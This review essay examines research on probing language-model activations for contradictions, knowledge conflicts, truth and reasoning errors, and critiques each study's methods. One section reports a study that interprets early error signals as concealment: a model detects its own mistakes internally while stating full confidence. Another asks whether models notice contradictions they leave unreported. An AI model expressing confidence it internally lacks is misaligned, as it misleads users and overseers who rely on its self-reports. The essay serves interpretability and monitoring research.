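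The evidence for the "single direction" of the title is weaker for contradictions than for news. A probe trained on one news set lost little accuracy on the other, but the researchers didn't test a news probe on ContraTales or a ContraTales probe on news. They did trace which layers contributed most to the score of a probe at layer 10. For both the news and the stories, layers 7 and 8 raised the score and layer 9 lowered it. But a probe could get its score from the same layers in both cases and still be right far more often in one.

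### What steering changed

The researchers tested whether the direction affects what a model writes by adding it to the activations of Gemma-2-2B at layer 10, once, at the start of each news summary. They varied the strength from −60 to +60 and generated 128 summaries at each strength. GPT-4.1 judged whether each summary contained claims the article did not support.

At +60 the rate of such claims was 0.86, and the summaries hardly ever repeated themselves. At −60 the rate fell to 0.35, but the repetition rate rose to 0.84. The direction clearly influences the output, but less invention seems to come with more repetition, and a summary that keeps repeating a phrase has little room for invented details.

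A search through a million passages of ordinary text supports the same conclusion. The passages with the lowest scores on the hallucination probe consistently contained repeated text, such as a forum question quoted in full by the next poster. The highest-scoring passages had no pattern that the researchers could identify, though they should have contained conflicts with the context if that was what the direction represented. *A Single Direction of Truth* steered only news summaries, so the experiment does not show whether any direction for the ContraTales contradictions affects what a model writes.

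### Prompts that clash with a model's memory

In a knowledge conflict, the text contradicts the answer the model would give without it. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, looked for signs of such conflicts in Meta's Llama3-8B. They first asked the model each question without supporting documents and recorded its answer. Then they asked again with a passage that supported either the recorded answer or a different one. They tested whether a probe could distinguish these two cases from the activations at the last token before the answer.

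By this definition, a passage counts as conflicting evidence for a given model if it disagrees with that model's memory, whichever is correct. If Llama's memory has the wrong author for a novel, a passage that names the right one is conflicting evidence.

The probe's accuracy was at chance in the earliest layers, began to rise around layer 8, peaked at about 90% in layers 13 and 14, and then declined slightly towards the output. Llama2-7B showed the same trend. The peak is near the middle of the network, as in Lee's Gemma experiment, though the two experiments' labels have little in common.

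Zhao and colleagues also tried to predict which source the model would follow when the two disagreed. The probe for this kept improving until layer 16, slightly later than the layer where the conflict signal peaked. They suggest that the model first detects the conflict and then selects a source. The order of the peaks is weak evidence for this sequence, because the model may begin to use information before the layer where a probe reads it best.

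A more basic doubt about the 90% is that a probe reading the last token before the answer may detect that an unexpected answer is coming. The model will usually repeat its remembered answer when the evidence supports it, and will sometimes give another when the evidence conflicts with it. The wording of the altered evidence may also help the probe. Comparing only cases in which the model sticks to its remembered answer would remove the first of these cues.

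In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 models of three sizes write Python code, then told them that a function they had used no longer existed and asked again. A model was relying on memory if it still used the function, and following the prompt if it avoided it. They also asked the models about capital cities and Olympic champions, using prompts that asserted a wrong answer.

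Bae and colleagues' probes, like Zhao and colleagues' second probe, predict which source an answer relies on, not whether a conflict is present. The probes worked well within each subject. When Bae and colleagues trained a probe on the factual questions and tested it on code, accuracy stayed close to 50% at most layers. The best result was 80.65%, between layers 18 and 21 of the 8-billion-parameter model. Since this is the highest result from dozens of layers across three models, it probably overstates the method's accuracy. A small neural network used in place of the linear probe also scored around 50%.

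Bae and colleagues draw two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. In discussing the transfer test, they doubt that these models have a strong, general, linear representation of knowledge conflict, but in their closing remarks they say that a large enough model does contain the general concept. The near-chance accuracy at most layers supports the doubt. Steering with the direction learned from factual questions was also weak, changing the source behind the 8B model's code in 12.6% of cases.

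If a probe trained to detect conflicts about capital cities can't detect one about Python, a probe trained on either topic is unlikely to detect that two steps in a proof are incompatible. Activations are still most useful for detecting knowledge conflicts, because they may reflect facts the model learned in training.

### What models report in words

A prompt can contradict what a model has learned without changing the model's answer. Bae and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B prompts that stated the wrong capital for a country, and the model still answered with the capital it remembered in 99% of cases. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model registered the false statement and rejected it or ignored it.

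Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, planted contradictions in sets of rules. With letters in place of the meaningless names used in the prompts, the rules are "if A then B", "if B then C", and so on up to F. The model is also told that A is true and C is false, and must answer whether F is true with True, False or Indeterminate. The premises contradict each other because A and the rules imply that C is true, so the benchmark counts only "Indeterminate" as correct. The contradiction concerns C instead of F so that the model has to work out C to find it and can't just match the question against the premises.

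Six of the seven instruction-tuned models, which answer directly, never gave the correct label. The seventh, Mistral Small 3.2, gave it once in 320 attempts. The nine models that write out their reasoning before answering did better, scoring from 0.075 to 0.725. The instruction-tuned models did not fail because they had trouble following the rules, since all seven scored 100% on 128-step chains without contradictions.

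The effect of the contradiction's position differed between models. A DeepSeek-R1 model built on Llama 8B scored 0.90 when the contradiction came last and 0.55 when it came first, while the 14B version of DeepSeek-R1 did better when the contradiction came first.

The scoring is open to dispute, so a score of zero may not mean that a model missed the contradiction. The prompt has no instruction to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so a logician could defend "True". The prompt also asks for a one-word final answer, and only that word is scored, so a model that described the conflict and then answered "True" would still fail. Islam and colleagues accept that a response may reflect how the model understood the labels. They read no activations, and they say that, without further controls, their results can't establish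 whether a model internally detected a contradiction.

Instructions strongly affect what models report. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, inserted flaws into 1,200 maths problems and tested 15 models, with and without asking them to check the premises. In one problem, a library has 50 books, half of them in English and 10% in German. The problem later says that 20% are in German and asks how many are in Spanish. One sample response gives an answer of 20 without mentioning the contradiction. Another points out the contradiction, uses the later figure and gives an answer of 15.

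The models pointed out between 4.0% and 40.5% of the flaws without the request, and between 53.5% and 77.9% with it. o4-mini's rate rose the most, from 4.0% to 74.2%. Half of the problems contained a contradiction, either between two premises or between the premises and an inserted inference, and the other half contained a mistake in a worked solution. The rates combine all these flaws, though Li and colleagues found direct contradictions easier to detect than the more complex errors.

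A model that finds a flaw when asked may not have noticed it unprompted, because the request may be what starts the search. On the easy problems, o4-mini wrote 331 tokens on average when the premises were sound and 782 when they were flawed, even though it hardly ever reported a flaw unprompted across the benchmark as a whole. The longer answers may be a sign that it noticed the flaws, or the flawed problems may just have been harder to solve because the numbers no longer fit together.

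Activations might show whether a model registered something that it left out of its answer. The LessWrong post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to decline to answer. The same model was among those that never answered "Indeterminate" in the study by Islam and colleagues. The post makes it more plausible that models detect contradictions without reporting them, but it doesn't demonstrate this, because an unanswerable question is not a contradiction.

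The rule chains would suit a direct test because the models are open, so their activations are available. Each contradictory prompt could be paired with a consistent one in which the false item is J instead of C, where J is a name that the rules never make true. The two prompts would have the same length, number of negations and question. If a probe could distinguish them in chains it was not trained on, while the model answered "True" to both, the activations would contain information about the contradiction that the answers did not.

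## Can a probe for truth be used to find contradictions?

A claim and its negation can't both be true, so a simple test for contradiction would be to score both with a truth probe and flag the pair if both scores are above 0.5. The test needs no labelled contradictions, and researchers already have truth probes that work well on simple facts. But it only detects inconsistent scores, and a text can contradict itself even when the probe's scores are consistent.

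### What the sum of two scores shows

The scores of 0.8 for "The bridge is open" and 0.7 for "The bridge is not open" add up to 1.5, but they should add up to 1. The excess can come from the model or the probe. The text under examination may contain no contradiction, since the researcher may have written the second sentence only for the test.

Suppose a travel guide gives the opening year of the Sydney Harbour Bridge as 1932 on one page and 1923 on another. If the model has learned the date, a good probe might score the claims 0.95 and 0.03. If the training data never mentioned the bridge, the scores might be 0.3 and 0.3, which is also coherent because both years could be wrong. The test flags nothing in either case, although the two claims contradict each other. If a probe's scores were perfectly coherent, the test would never flag a contradiction, so it can succeed only where the scores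 are incoherent.

Someone also has to pick out the two claims and know that they can't both be true. This is easy when the second claim is the first with "not" added. When a long guide gives two opening dates for a bridge, most of the work of detecting the contradiction is finding both dates and realising that a bridge opens only once, and the truth probe doesn't do either.

### Training a probe to be consistent

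Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned the sum rule into a way of training a probe without labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and save the model's activations for both versions. From each vector they subtract the average for its group, so that the probe can't simply read off the final word. They then fit a linear probe p that makes this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

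L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

Here x⁺ is the "Yes" version and x⁻ is the "No" version. The first term is zero when the two scores sum to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving everything 0.5, so the second term pushes the lower of the two scores towards 0. The second term alone would allow a score of 0 for everything, which the first term rules out.

| Scores for "Yes" and "No" | First term | Second term | Loss |
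|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of the questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted to balance the two options, scored 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels scored 83.7%. In one test, when they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the activations still carried correct answers that the model had stopped giving. None of the datasets tested whether CCS can detect self-contradiction.

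The training makes the probe less useful for finding contradictions, because it searches for a direction along which a claim and its negation get opposite scores. If the model represented both as true along some direction, that direction would have a high loss, so the search would move away from it and the probe would miss this evidence of inconsistency. One direction can't fit every pair perfectly, so some pairs will still break the sum rule, but a bad fit may as easily come from an error in the probe as from an inconsistency in the model. Training on labels has a similar effect when the training set contains both forms of each claim, because the two forms then have opposite labels.

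The final score hides any remaining inconsistency because Burns and colleagues average p(x⁺) with 1 − p(x⁻). Scores of 0.8 and 0.7 give a final score of 0.55, and so do scores of 0.55 and 0.45. The final score therefore doesn't distinguish a conflict between two confident scores from mild uncertainty.

Consistent scores don't guarantee truth here either. A probe that assigned "Yes" to every question about animals and "No" to every other question would have a loss of zero. *Truth-value judgment in language models* cites a proof by Farquhar and colleagues that every CCS probe has an arbitrary counterpart with the same loss. In practice, according to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), subtracting the averages removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge.

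### The Contradiction Index

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, use CCS to test whether models treat opposed statements as opposed. They pair a harmful statement with a safe one on the same topic, add "Yes" and "No" to each, and fit a CCS probe to the resulting four texts. The loss directly pushes apart only the scores of the "Yes" and "No" versions of the same statement, so the scores of the two opposed statements can still be inconsistent after training.

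Let a and a′ be the scores of the safe statement with "Yes" and with "No", and let b and b′ be those of the harmful one. The Contradiction Index is

CI = ab + a′b′

Suppose the probe gives the safe and harmful statements scores of 0.85 and 0.88 with "Yes", and 0.15 and 0.12 with "No". The index is then 0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.12, or about 0.77. If the scores are 0.92 and 0.14 with "Yes", and 0.08 and 0.86 with "No", the index is about 0.20. A high index means the probe scores both statements as true or both as false.

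Index values near 0.5 are harder to interpret, because a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything has an index of 0.5. In the larger models, the layers that separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy had a median index of 0.41, not far below 0.5. A low index can also be misleading, since one of the paper's invented examples has an index of 0.13 even though it is labelled as having no polarity.

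The second metric, Polar Consistency, compares agreement with one statement to rejection of the other:

PC = ½[(a − b′)² + (a′ − b)²] · sign(a − b) · sign(b′ − a′)

This version of the formula follows the definition in the paper's text, because the displayed formula has a misprint in its last factor. Sadiekh and colleagues take small positive values as consistent and negative values as a sign that the model agrees with both statements or rejects both. The second reading doesn't follow from the algebra. If each statement's "Yes" and "No" scores sum to 1, as the CCS loss encourages, the formula reduces to (a + b − 1)², the square of the excess from the sum test, which can't be negative. Scores of 0.85 and 0.88 then give +0.53, although the probe scores both statements as true. A negative value can arise only when a statement's "Yes" and "No" scores don't sum to 1, as in the paper's example,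 where the harmful statement scores 0.84 with "Yes" and 0.46 with "No".

Sadiekh and colleagues also replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models this changed Polar Consistency by 0.274 on average and the index by 0.322, so both metrics depend on the negation. They warn against relying on any one of their metrics alone and note that the scores aren't probabilities in the usual sense.

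The index describes how a model and a probe together handle a topic, but neither metric detects contradictory text. The model reads each statement separately, so no single input contains the contradiction, and the researchers knew in advance which statements to pair. The pairs also have to be real opposites. Sadiekh and colleagues describe the dataset as built strictly by negation, but it pairs "Men should not show vulnerability" with "Men can show vulnerability and be respected". Someone could hold both views, thinking that men can show vulnerability without losing respect but still shouldn't.

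### Negation and logical combination

A sum test is useless if the probe ignores the word "not". Such a probe would give "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" the same high score, and the test would flag every fact the model has learned.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* measured how common this problem is. The researchers trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negations of those statements. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

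| Model | Topics passed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

The paper concludes that the inconsistency lies in the weaker models, not the probes, because the same simple probes succeed on a stronger model. This disputes earlier work by Levinstein and Herrmann, who had blamed the probing methods. The argument is reasonable, but a weaker model might represent the truth of negated statements along a different direction, which a probe trained only on affirmative statements would miss. The probe's scores could then be inconsistent even if the model was consistent.

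Passing is also easy, because an AUROC just above 0.5 is enough, and that is barely better than chance. Even a perfect AUROC wouldn't make the sum test work. Suppose that true negated statements score 0.9 and false ones score 0.6. The probe ranks them perfectly, but "Paris is not in France" gets 0.6 and "Paris is in France" gets 0.9, so the test flags the pair. The sum test needs affirmative and negated statements to be scored on the same scale, and AUROC measures only the order of scores within one of those groups.

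One could instead join the two suspect claims with "and" and score the result, since a contradiction can't be true. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single statements generalized to conjunctions on every topic. They also generalized to statements joined by "or", though less well on three of the topics. But a conjunction is false whenever either half is false, so even a perfectly accurate truth probe can't distinguish contradictions from other false conjunctions. It should give a low score both to "The bridge opened in 1932 and it opened in 1923" and to "The bridge opened in 1923 and it is in Sydney", which is false but not contradictory.

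### When earlier text shifts the score

A more promising approach is to score a claim twice, once alone and once after the text that precedes it. If the earlier text contradicts the claim, the score should fall. *Truth-value judgment in language models* measured the shift that such a detector would rely on, but did not build one.

In one dataset, the model reads a school science question, such as whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. It may then read that certain relevant statements are correct, for example that December falls in winter there, or that they are incorrect. The probe scores a proposed answer. For Llama2-7B, a logistic regression probe trained without any such premises gave these average scores:

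| Premises in the prompt | Answer the premises support | Answer they contradict |
|---|---|---|
| Called correct | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 |

Without premises, the average score was 0.50. A probe trained on prompts with affirmed premises separated the two scores in the top row further, to 0.92 and 0.10. The scores clearly depend on the preceding text, though some of the gap may come from what the model learned about the seasons in training.

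The probes also respond to irrelevant premises. When a probe was trained without premises, random characters or an unrelated statement in place of the real premise typically moved its score about as far as the real premise did. When a probe was trained with premises, these replacements moved its score a little over half as far as the real premise did. A detector that flagged any large shift would therefore raise many false alarms on text that merely changes the subject.

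Denials cause a subtler error. The other dataset consists of descriptions of a picture that the model can't see. Descriptions that contradicted the premise scored 0.31 on average when the prompt called the premise correct, and 0.28 when it called the premise incorrect. A text that denies that children are playing in water and then says they are asleep in bed is consistent, but this probe would score the second statement at least as low as if the text had affirmed the first. The probe appears to respond to the conflict between the statements without accounting for the text's rejection of one of them. This would be a serious weakness in reasoning traces, where models often reject their own earlier claims.

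The researchers also moved the activations of affirmed premises in Llama2-13B towards "false". This lowered the scores of answers that followed from the premises, by around ten percentage points at most, and raised the scores of answers that the premises contradicted. So the truth direction seems to carry some of the information by which one statement affects the next. That makes it a sensible place to look for contradictions, even if the score itself is a poor detector.

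### Sentences about the probe itself

*Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) argues that no truth probe can be right about every sentence. Its example is the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the sentence is true, the probe scores it as false, which is wrong. If the sentence is false, the probe scores it as true, which is also wrong. The argument adapts Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for all of its own sentences.

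A probe with graded scores can avoid the simplest version of the liar paradox. If x is the truth score of "This sentence is not true", then x must equal 1 − x, and a score of 0.5 satisfies this. But the paradox returns with "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5". If the score is 0.5 or above, the sentence is false and should have scored low. If the score is below 0.5, the sentence is true and should have scored high.

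Jansma trained a truth probe on Qwen3.5-4B using 120 sentences. It correctly classified 94% of 36 new sentences, but its scores for paradoxical sentences were scattered. He presents the experiment as a toy illustration, and the argument doesn't depend on it.

The argument applies to any classifier that a sentence can describe, including one that reads only the text, so it has little to do with directions, despite the title. It rules out a probe that is correct about all sentences. It gives no reason to expect errors on two claims that give different opening dates for a bridge, since neither claim mentions the probe. The argument also doesn't transfer directly to contradiction detectors. If a detector doesn't flag the sentence "The detector does not flag this sentence as contradictory," the sentence is true and the detector is right, so no paradox arises.

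The only ordinary sentences Jansma's probe got wrong were about arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five". This result matters more for reasoning traces.

### Probes that follow a persona

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models labelled as true 41% to 89% of the falsehoods believed at that time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes' scores also shifted towards "true".

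Ghosh tested whether changes in what the model represents as true explain the persona's effect on its answers. Removing the truth directions from the activations reduced that effect by only 0% to 13%. A probe placed where the model generates its answer accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect, even though its scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94. Most of the effect must therefore come from some other mechanism. Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect and less sure of the mechanism, and the tests cover only linear probes, so a nonlinear representation of truth might still contribute.

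There is some doubt about the shift in the probes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compares claims that people in a persona's era believed with claims on the same topics that they did not believe, all of them false today. It found that prompting a model to play a role changed its statements but had little effect on its representation of truth. The two results may differ because of the personas, the statements or the probes.

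If Ghosh is right, a truth score doesn't reveal an opinion that the model holds whatever role it plays. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* makes a similar point about prompting, which is that everything in the prompt can influence the answer, however cleverly it is worded. If Ghosh is right, an inconsistent pair of truth scores would also be a poor guide to whether the model is about to contradict itself, because the answer mostly doesn't depend on them. Consistent with this, The Decoder reports in *AI models don't have a unified "self"* that Anthropic found its model Claude uses one mechanism for the fact that bananas are yellow and a separate one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true.

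None of this prevents a probe from detecting contradictions in text, because a detector needs only a signal that reliably accompanies contradiction, even if the signal doesn't cause it. But the persona result affects which scores can be compared. If a model says as the scholar that the sun circles the Earth, then says in its own voice that the Earth circles the sun, a probe might score both statements as true. The statements conflict, but flagging them would be a false alarm because the model was speaking for two different people.

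## Do activations reveal conflicts and mistakes in a model's own reasoning?

Researchers can't know in advance whether or where a contradiction will appear in a model's reasoning trace, so they have to label the trace after the model has written it. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) come fairly close to labelling contradictions because they mark individual claims within a trace. But they compare each claim with something outside the trace, such as an image, not with the model's other claims. Other researchers label only whether the final answer is wrong.

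### Claims that clash with an image, a prompt or known facts

Tang and colleagues tested three models that accept images as well as text and reason step by step before answering. They gave the models tasks with three kinds of knowledge conflict:

- An image disagrees with the prompt. For example, a picture of people at leisure comes with a description of an emergency.
- An image disagrees with what the model learned in training, as in an AI-generated picture of a boat sailing on desert sand.
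- The prompt disagrees with what the model learned. It asks a question, lists several false answers, and tells the model to use its own knowledge if they are wrong.

A conflict in the task may not affect the reasoning, since a model can still describe the boat correctly. To find where conflicts did affect it, Tang and colleagues had GPT-5 split 7,522 traces into about 155,000 short claims and label each one as supported or as one of the three kinds of conflict. Human annotators checked a tenth of the labels and agreed closely with one another (kappa of 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Depending on the model, 78% to 90% of the traces had at least one conflicting claim.

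In practice, the conflict label marks false claims. Suppose an image shows a boat on sand. If the model writes that the boat is on water, the claim contradicts the image and counts as a conflict. If it writes that the boat is on sand and that this is odd, the claim counts as supported, even though the model has pointed out the clash. A claim can also be labeled a conflict when the model misread the image and had no internal conflict. The probe therefore learns to detect false claims and may miss passages in which the model openly weighs conflicting evidence.

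The probe is a linear classifier with four outputs, one for each of three kinds of conflict and one for no conflict. On single tokens, it correctly left 88.7% of those outside conflicting claims unflagged but missed 46.6% of those inside. Tokens in conflicting claims are rare, so false alarms can outnumber correct flags. If one token in 20 belonged to a conflicting claim, about four in five flagged tokens would be false alarms.

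The probe did much better when Tang and colleagues scored each claim by its highest-scoring token. AUROC for the three kinds of conflict was 0.93 to 0.99, and at a false positive rate of 10% the probe found 77% to 98% of the cases. This scoring requires knowing where each claim begins and ends. GPT-5 identified those boundaries from the finished trace, so a detector that runs while the model writes would not have them.

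Tang and colleagues conclude that conflicts are linearly separable, because a small neural network did no better than the linear probe. This is broadly true for identifying each kind of conflict, but the neural network was better at detecting whether there was any conflict at all. On tokens inside the labelled claims, its AUROC for detecting conflict was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the linear probe.

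### What the datasets give away

Each kind of conflict came from its own dataset, with its own style of prompt. For example, the prompts for the odd pictures required a four-part answer, while those with false answers all shared one template. A probe could therefore identify the kind of conflict from the task alone.

The token counts that Tang and colleagues report allow a rough comparison between the linear probe and a classifier that flags every token from one dataset and no others. This classifier's AUROC for that dataset's conflicts is 1 − q/2, where q is the dataset's share of all negative tokens. The table gives the range for each over the three models.

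| Conflict | Recognising the dataset only | Linear probe on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image against learned knowledge | 0.86–0.95 | 0.86–0.91 |
| Prompt against learned knowledge | 0.88–0.96 | 0.92–0.97 |
| Image against prompt | 0.60–0.78 | about 0.95 |

The calculation assumes that each kind of conflict occurs only in its own dataset and that the test pooled all three datasets. If so, for conflicts between image and prompt, the probe clearly detected more than which dataset an example came from, but the other two scores are weak evidence that it did. All three models worked on the same datasets, so they would share this artefact. The pattern's appearance in all three therefore doesn't rule it out, though Tang and colleagues argue that it makes an artefact unlikely.

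The location of the signal also varied between models. The probes worked best at layers 15 to 22 in the two smaller models, which have 28 layers each. In the third model, which has 40 layers, the scores stayed high up to layer 39, where Tang and colleagues placed their probe. They describe a "conflict encoding stage" in the middle-to-late layers, but layer 39 is the second-to-last layer, where the activations are close to determining the next word.

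Tang and colleagues also used the probe to steer the models' output. At each token, the probe scored the five likeliest continuations, and the method favoured those rated least likely to lead to a conflict. In one model, R1-Onevision, the rate of conflicts between image and prompt fell from 10% to 2%, while the rate of conflicts between prompt and learned knowledge stayed at 15%. If the same probe both guides the output and counts the conflicts, some of that fall is automatic. A separate language model also checked the claims and found about 30% fewer obvious errors, which is better evidence.

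Adding a learned direction to the activations was less reliable. In R1-Onevision, it raised the rate of conflicts between prompt and learned knowledge from 15% to 20%. All the methods worked better for pushing models towards the image or the true facts than towards the false source.

### Mistakes that contradict nothing

Error probes are trained on traces labelled by whether the final answer is right, so they give only indirect evidence of contradiction. A mistaken step need not contradict anything else in the trace. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a farmer has 52 cows that each produce five litres of milk a day. The model calculates a daily total of 260 litres, then multiplies by 30 to get the weekly total. The answer is wrong, but no two claims in the trace conflict, because the number of days in a week doesn't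 appear in it. A trace can also contradict itself and still reach the right answer.

Yuan and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on the activations at the last token of each trace. They then compared the probe with other ways of detecting when Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, gave wrong answers to 200 new maths problems.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.95 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.82 |
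| Contrast-consistent search | 0.72 |
| Probability the model gave its own text | 0.68 |
| Confidence the model stated | 0.67 |

The model's self-reported confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 4.55 for wrong traces and 4.87 for correct ones. Its confidence in the answer about the cows was 5, while the probe gave that trace an error score of 0.93.

The figure of 0.95 comes from the most favourable case. Yuan and colleagues report scores from 0.72 to 0.96 for five models on new problems. The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.98, but only in cross-validation on 100 problems, with the layer chosen using that same score. None of the experiments on generated reasoning described here used a larger model, so they don't show what happens in frontier models.

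The high scores may also reflect solutions that were cut off before the answer. The 72B model solved 33% of the training problems, while the 3B model solved 53%, possibly because Yuan and colleagues limited the traces to 512 or 1,024 tokens. A trace cut off before the answer would count as wrong and end in the middle of a calculation, so a probe could flag it without detecting any mistake. Yuan and colleagues don't report how many traces reached the limit.

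### Warning signs at the first step

By the end of the first reasoning step, the probe already had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used only the words of that step. Yuan and colleagues interpret the gap as concealment, meaning that the model detects its errors but expresses confidence in them.

These two figures should be compared with each other, not with the 0.95. The early result comes from a smaller comparison of 89 traces, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.84. In that comparison, the probe scored only 0.80 even at the end of the trace. Yuan and colleagues did not test a text classifier on whole traces, so we can't tell from their experiment how close to 0.95 one could get from the text alone.

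The early signal may simply reflect how hard the problem is. The activations at the end of the first step depend on the question as well as the step, so a probe could measure difficulty from them and predict a wrong answer before the model has made any mistake. The text classifier received only the step, so giving it the question too would make the comparison fairer.

To control for problem difficulty, Yuan and colleagues sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong traces for the same problem. In four models, wrong traces got higher error scores on average, by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. The difference for Qwen2.5-3B was 0.55, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 if the scores are normally distributed, compared with 0.95 for traces from different problems. In a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1, right traces scored slightly higher than wrong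 ones, but only 14 problems had both kinds and the difference could easily be due to chance. The probe probably detects something about the individual trace, but much of its success seems to come from differences between problems.

### Trying to repair the reasoning

If a probe mostly measures how hard a problem is, it should be of little use for choosing between several answers to the same problem. Yuan and colleagues found this when they sampled 12 traces per problem from the 3B model and kept the one with the lowest error score. Accuracy was 62%, compared with 56% for choosing at random and 75% for taking the most common answer. At least one of the 12 traces was right for 88% of the problems.

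Other repairs did little. Asking the model to revise every answer lowered accuracy by three percentage points. Asking it to revise only the wrong ones, which requires knowing the correct answers, raised accuracy by one point. Subtracting the probe's error direction while the model wrote changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 points, depending on the model and the strength of the subtraction.

Yuan and colleagues consider activation patching the strongest test of whether the signal affects the reasoning. They mixed activations from a correct trace into a new attempt at the same problem. With an equal mix, accuracy fell from 65% to 0% in the 3B model and from 33% to 7% in the 7B model, because the output became incoherent. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it indicates the reasoning has gone wrong but can't be used to correct it.

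The patching test doesn't justify such a firm conclusion. A vector from one trace also encodes details such as the last word and the current stage of the calculation, so mixing it with a vector from another trace may garble both. Replacing the vector entirely did less damage in the 3B model, leaving accuracy at 35%, which suggests that mixing caused some of the harm. When Yuan and colleagues subtracted only the error direction in the same test, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 33% to 47%. These percentages fit a set of 15 problems, so the gain may be only two more correct answers. That is too few to show that the direction matters, but the result doesn't support the claim that the direction has no effect.

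### A harder test on longer traces

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with a much better text baseline. They collected 144,000 traces from each of two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 35,854 hard maths problems. Their probe is a small neural network that reads activations from two layers, step by step, and predicts whether the final answer will be correct. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models.

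The text baseline used 11 simple features, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks in the trace and where the final answer appears. Its AUROC was 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. Combining the probe's score with these features raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.04, so the probe added information. But the probe's lead over the text baseline was smaller than the 0.05 margin that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance.

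The wording of a reasoning trace can reveal a lot about whether it will fail. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (Sourav and Balwani, 2026) studied traces from logic puzzles without using activations and found that wrong traces repeat the same kinds of operation more often than correct ones.

Subhnil and colleagues also examined which failures the probe missed. They restarted the model from points along each wrong trace, usually eight or 16 times per point, and counted how often it reached the right answer. This gave three kinds of wrong trace:

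| Kind of wrong trace | Result of restarting | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of reach | The model almost never succeeds, even from the beginning | 72% | 80% |
| Lost partway | The model can succeed early on, but almost never after a certain step | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | The model can still succeed from the last point tested | 49% | 47% |

A wrong trace counts as missed if the probe gives it at least a 50% chance of being correct. About 83% of the 8B model's traces were correct, so a well-calibrated probe will seldom give a trace less than a 50% chance. This helps explain the high miss rates. A higher cutoff would catch more wrong traces but would also flag more correct ones.

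The difference between lost traces and near misses remained after Subhnil and colleagues controlled for trace length, difficulty and other variables. The probe still missed lost traces more often, by about 12 percentage points for the 8B model and four for the 4B model. But they also trained another probe on the same layers, using the success rates of the restarted runs as labels for the wrong traces, and it gave lost traces a lower chance of being correct than near misses. Which errors a probe misses may therefore depend more on its training than on the activations.

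### Finding the step that ruins a trace

When a reasoning trace goes wrong partway through, a useful detector would identify the step after which the model could no longer recover. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to do this for the 4B model and compared it with a rule that ignores the trace's content and always picks a step a fixed fraction of the way through. The rule is a strong baseline because that step usually comes late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model.

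The rule's prediction was within two steps of the fatal step in 46.9% of cases, and the probe's in 46.3%. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging five probes' predictions beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points, but only under one of two training settings. At the 8B model size, Subhnil and colleagues tested only a probe trained on the restart success rates, which scored 42.9% against the rule's 50.3%. Each step has at least 400 tokens, so a successful prediction could be 800 tokens or more from the right place.

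The ordinary correctness probe's estimate of success was also nearly the same at the fatal step as at other steps in similar positions. It was 0.005 lower for the 8B model, and Subhnil and colleagues detected no difference for the 4B model.

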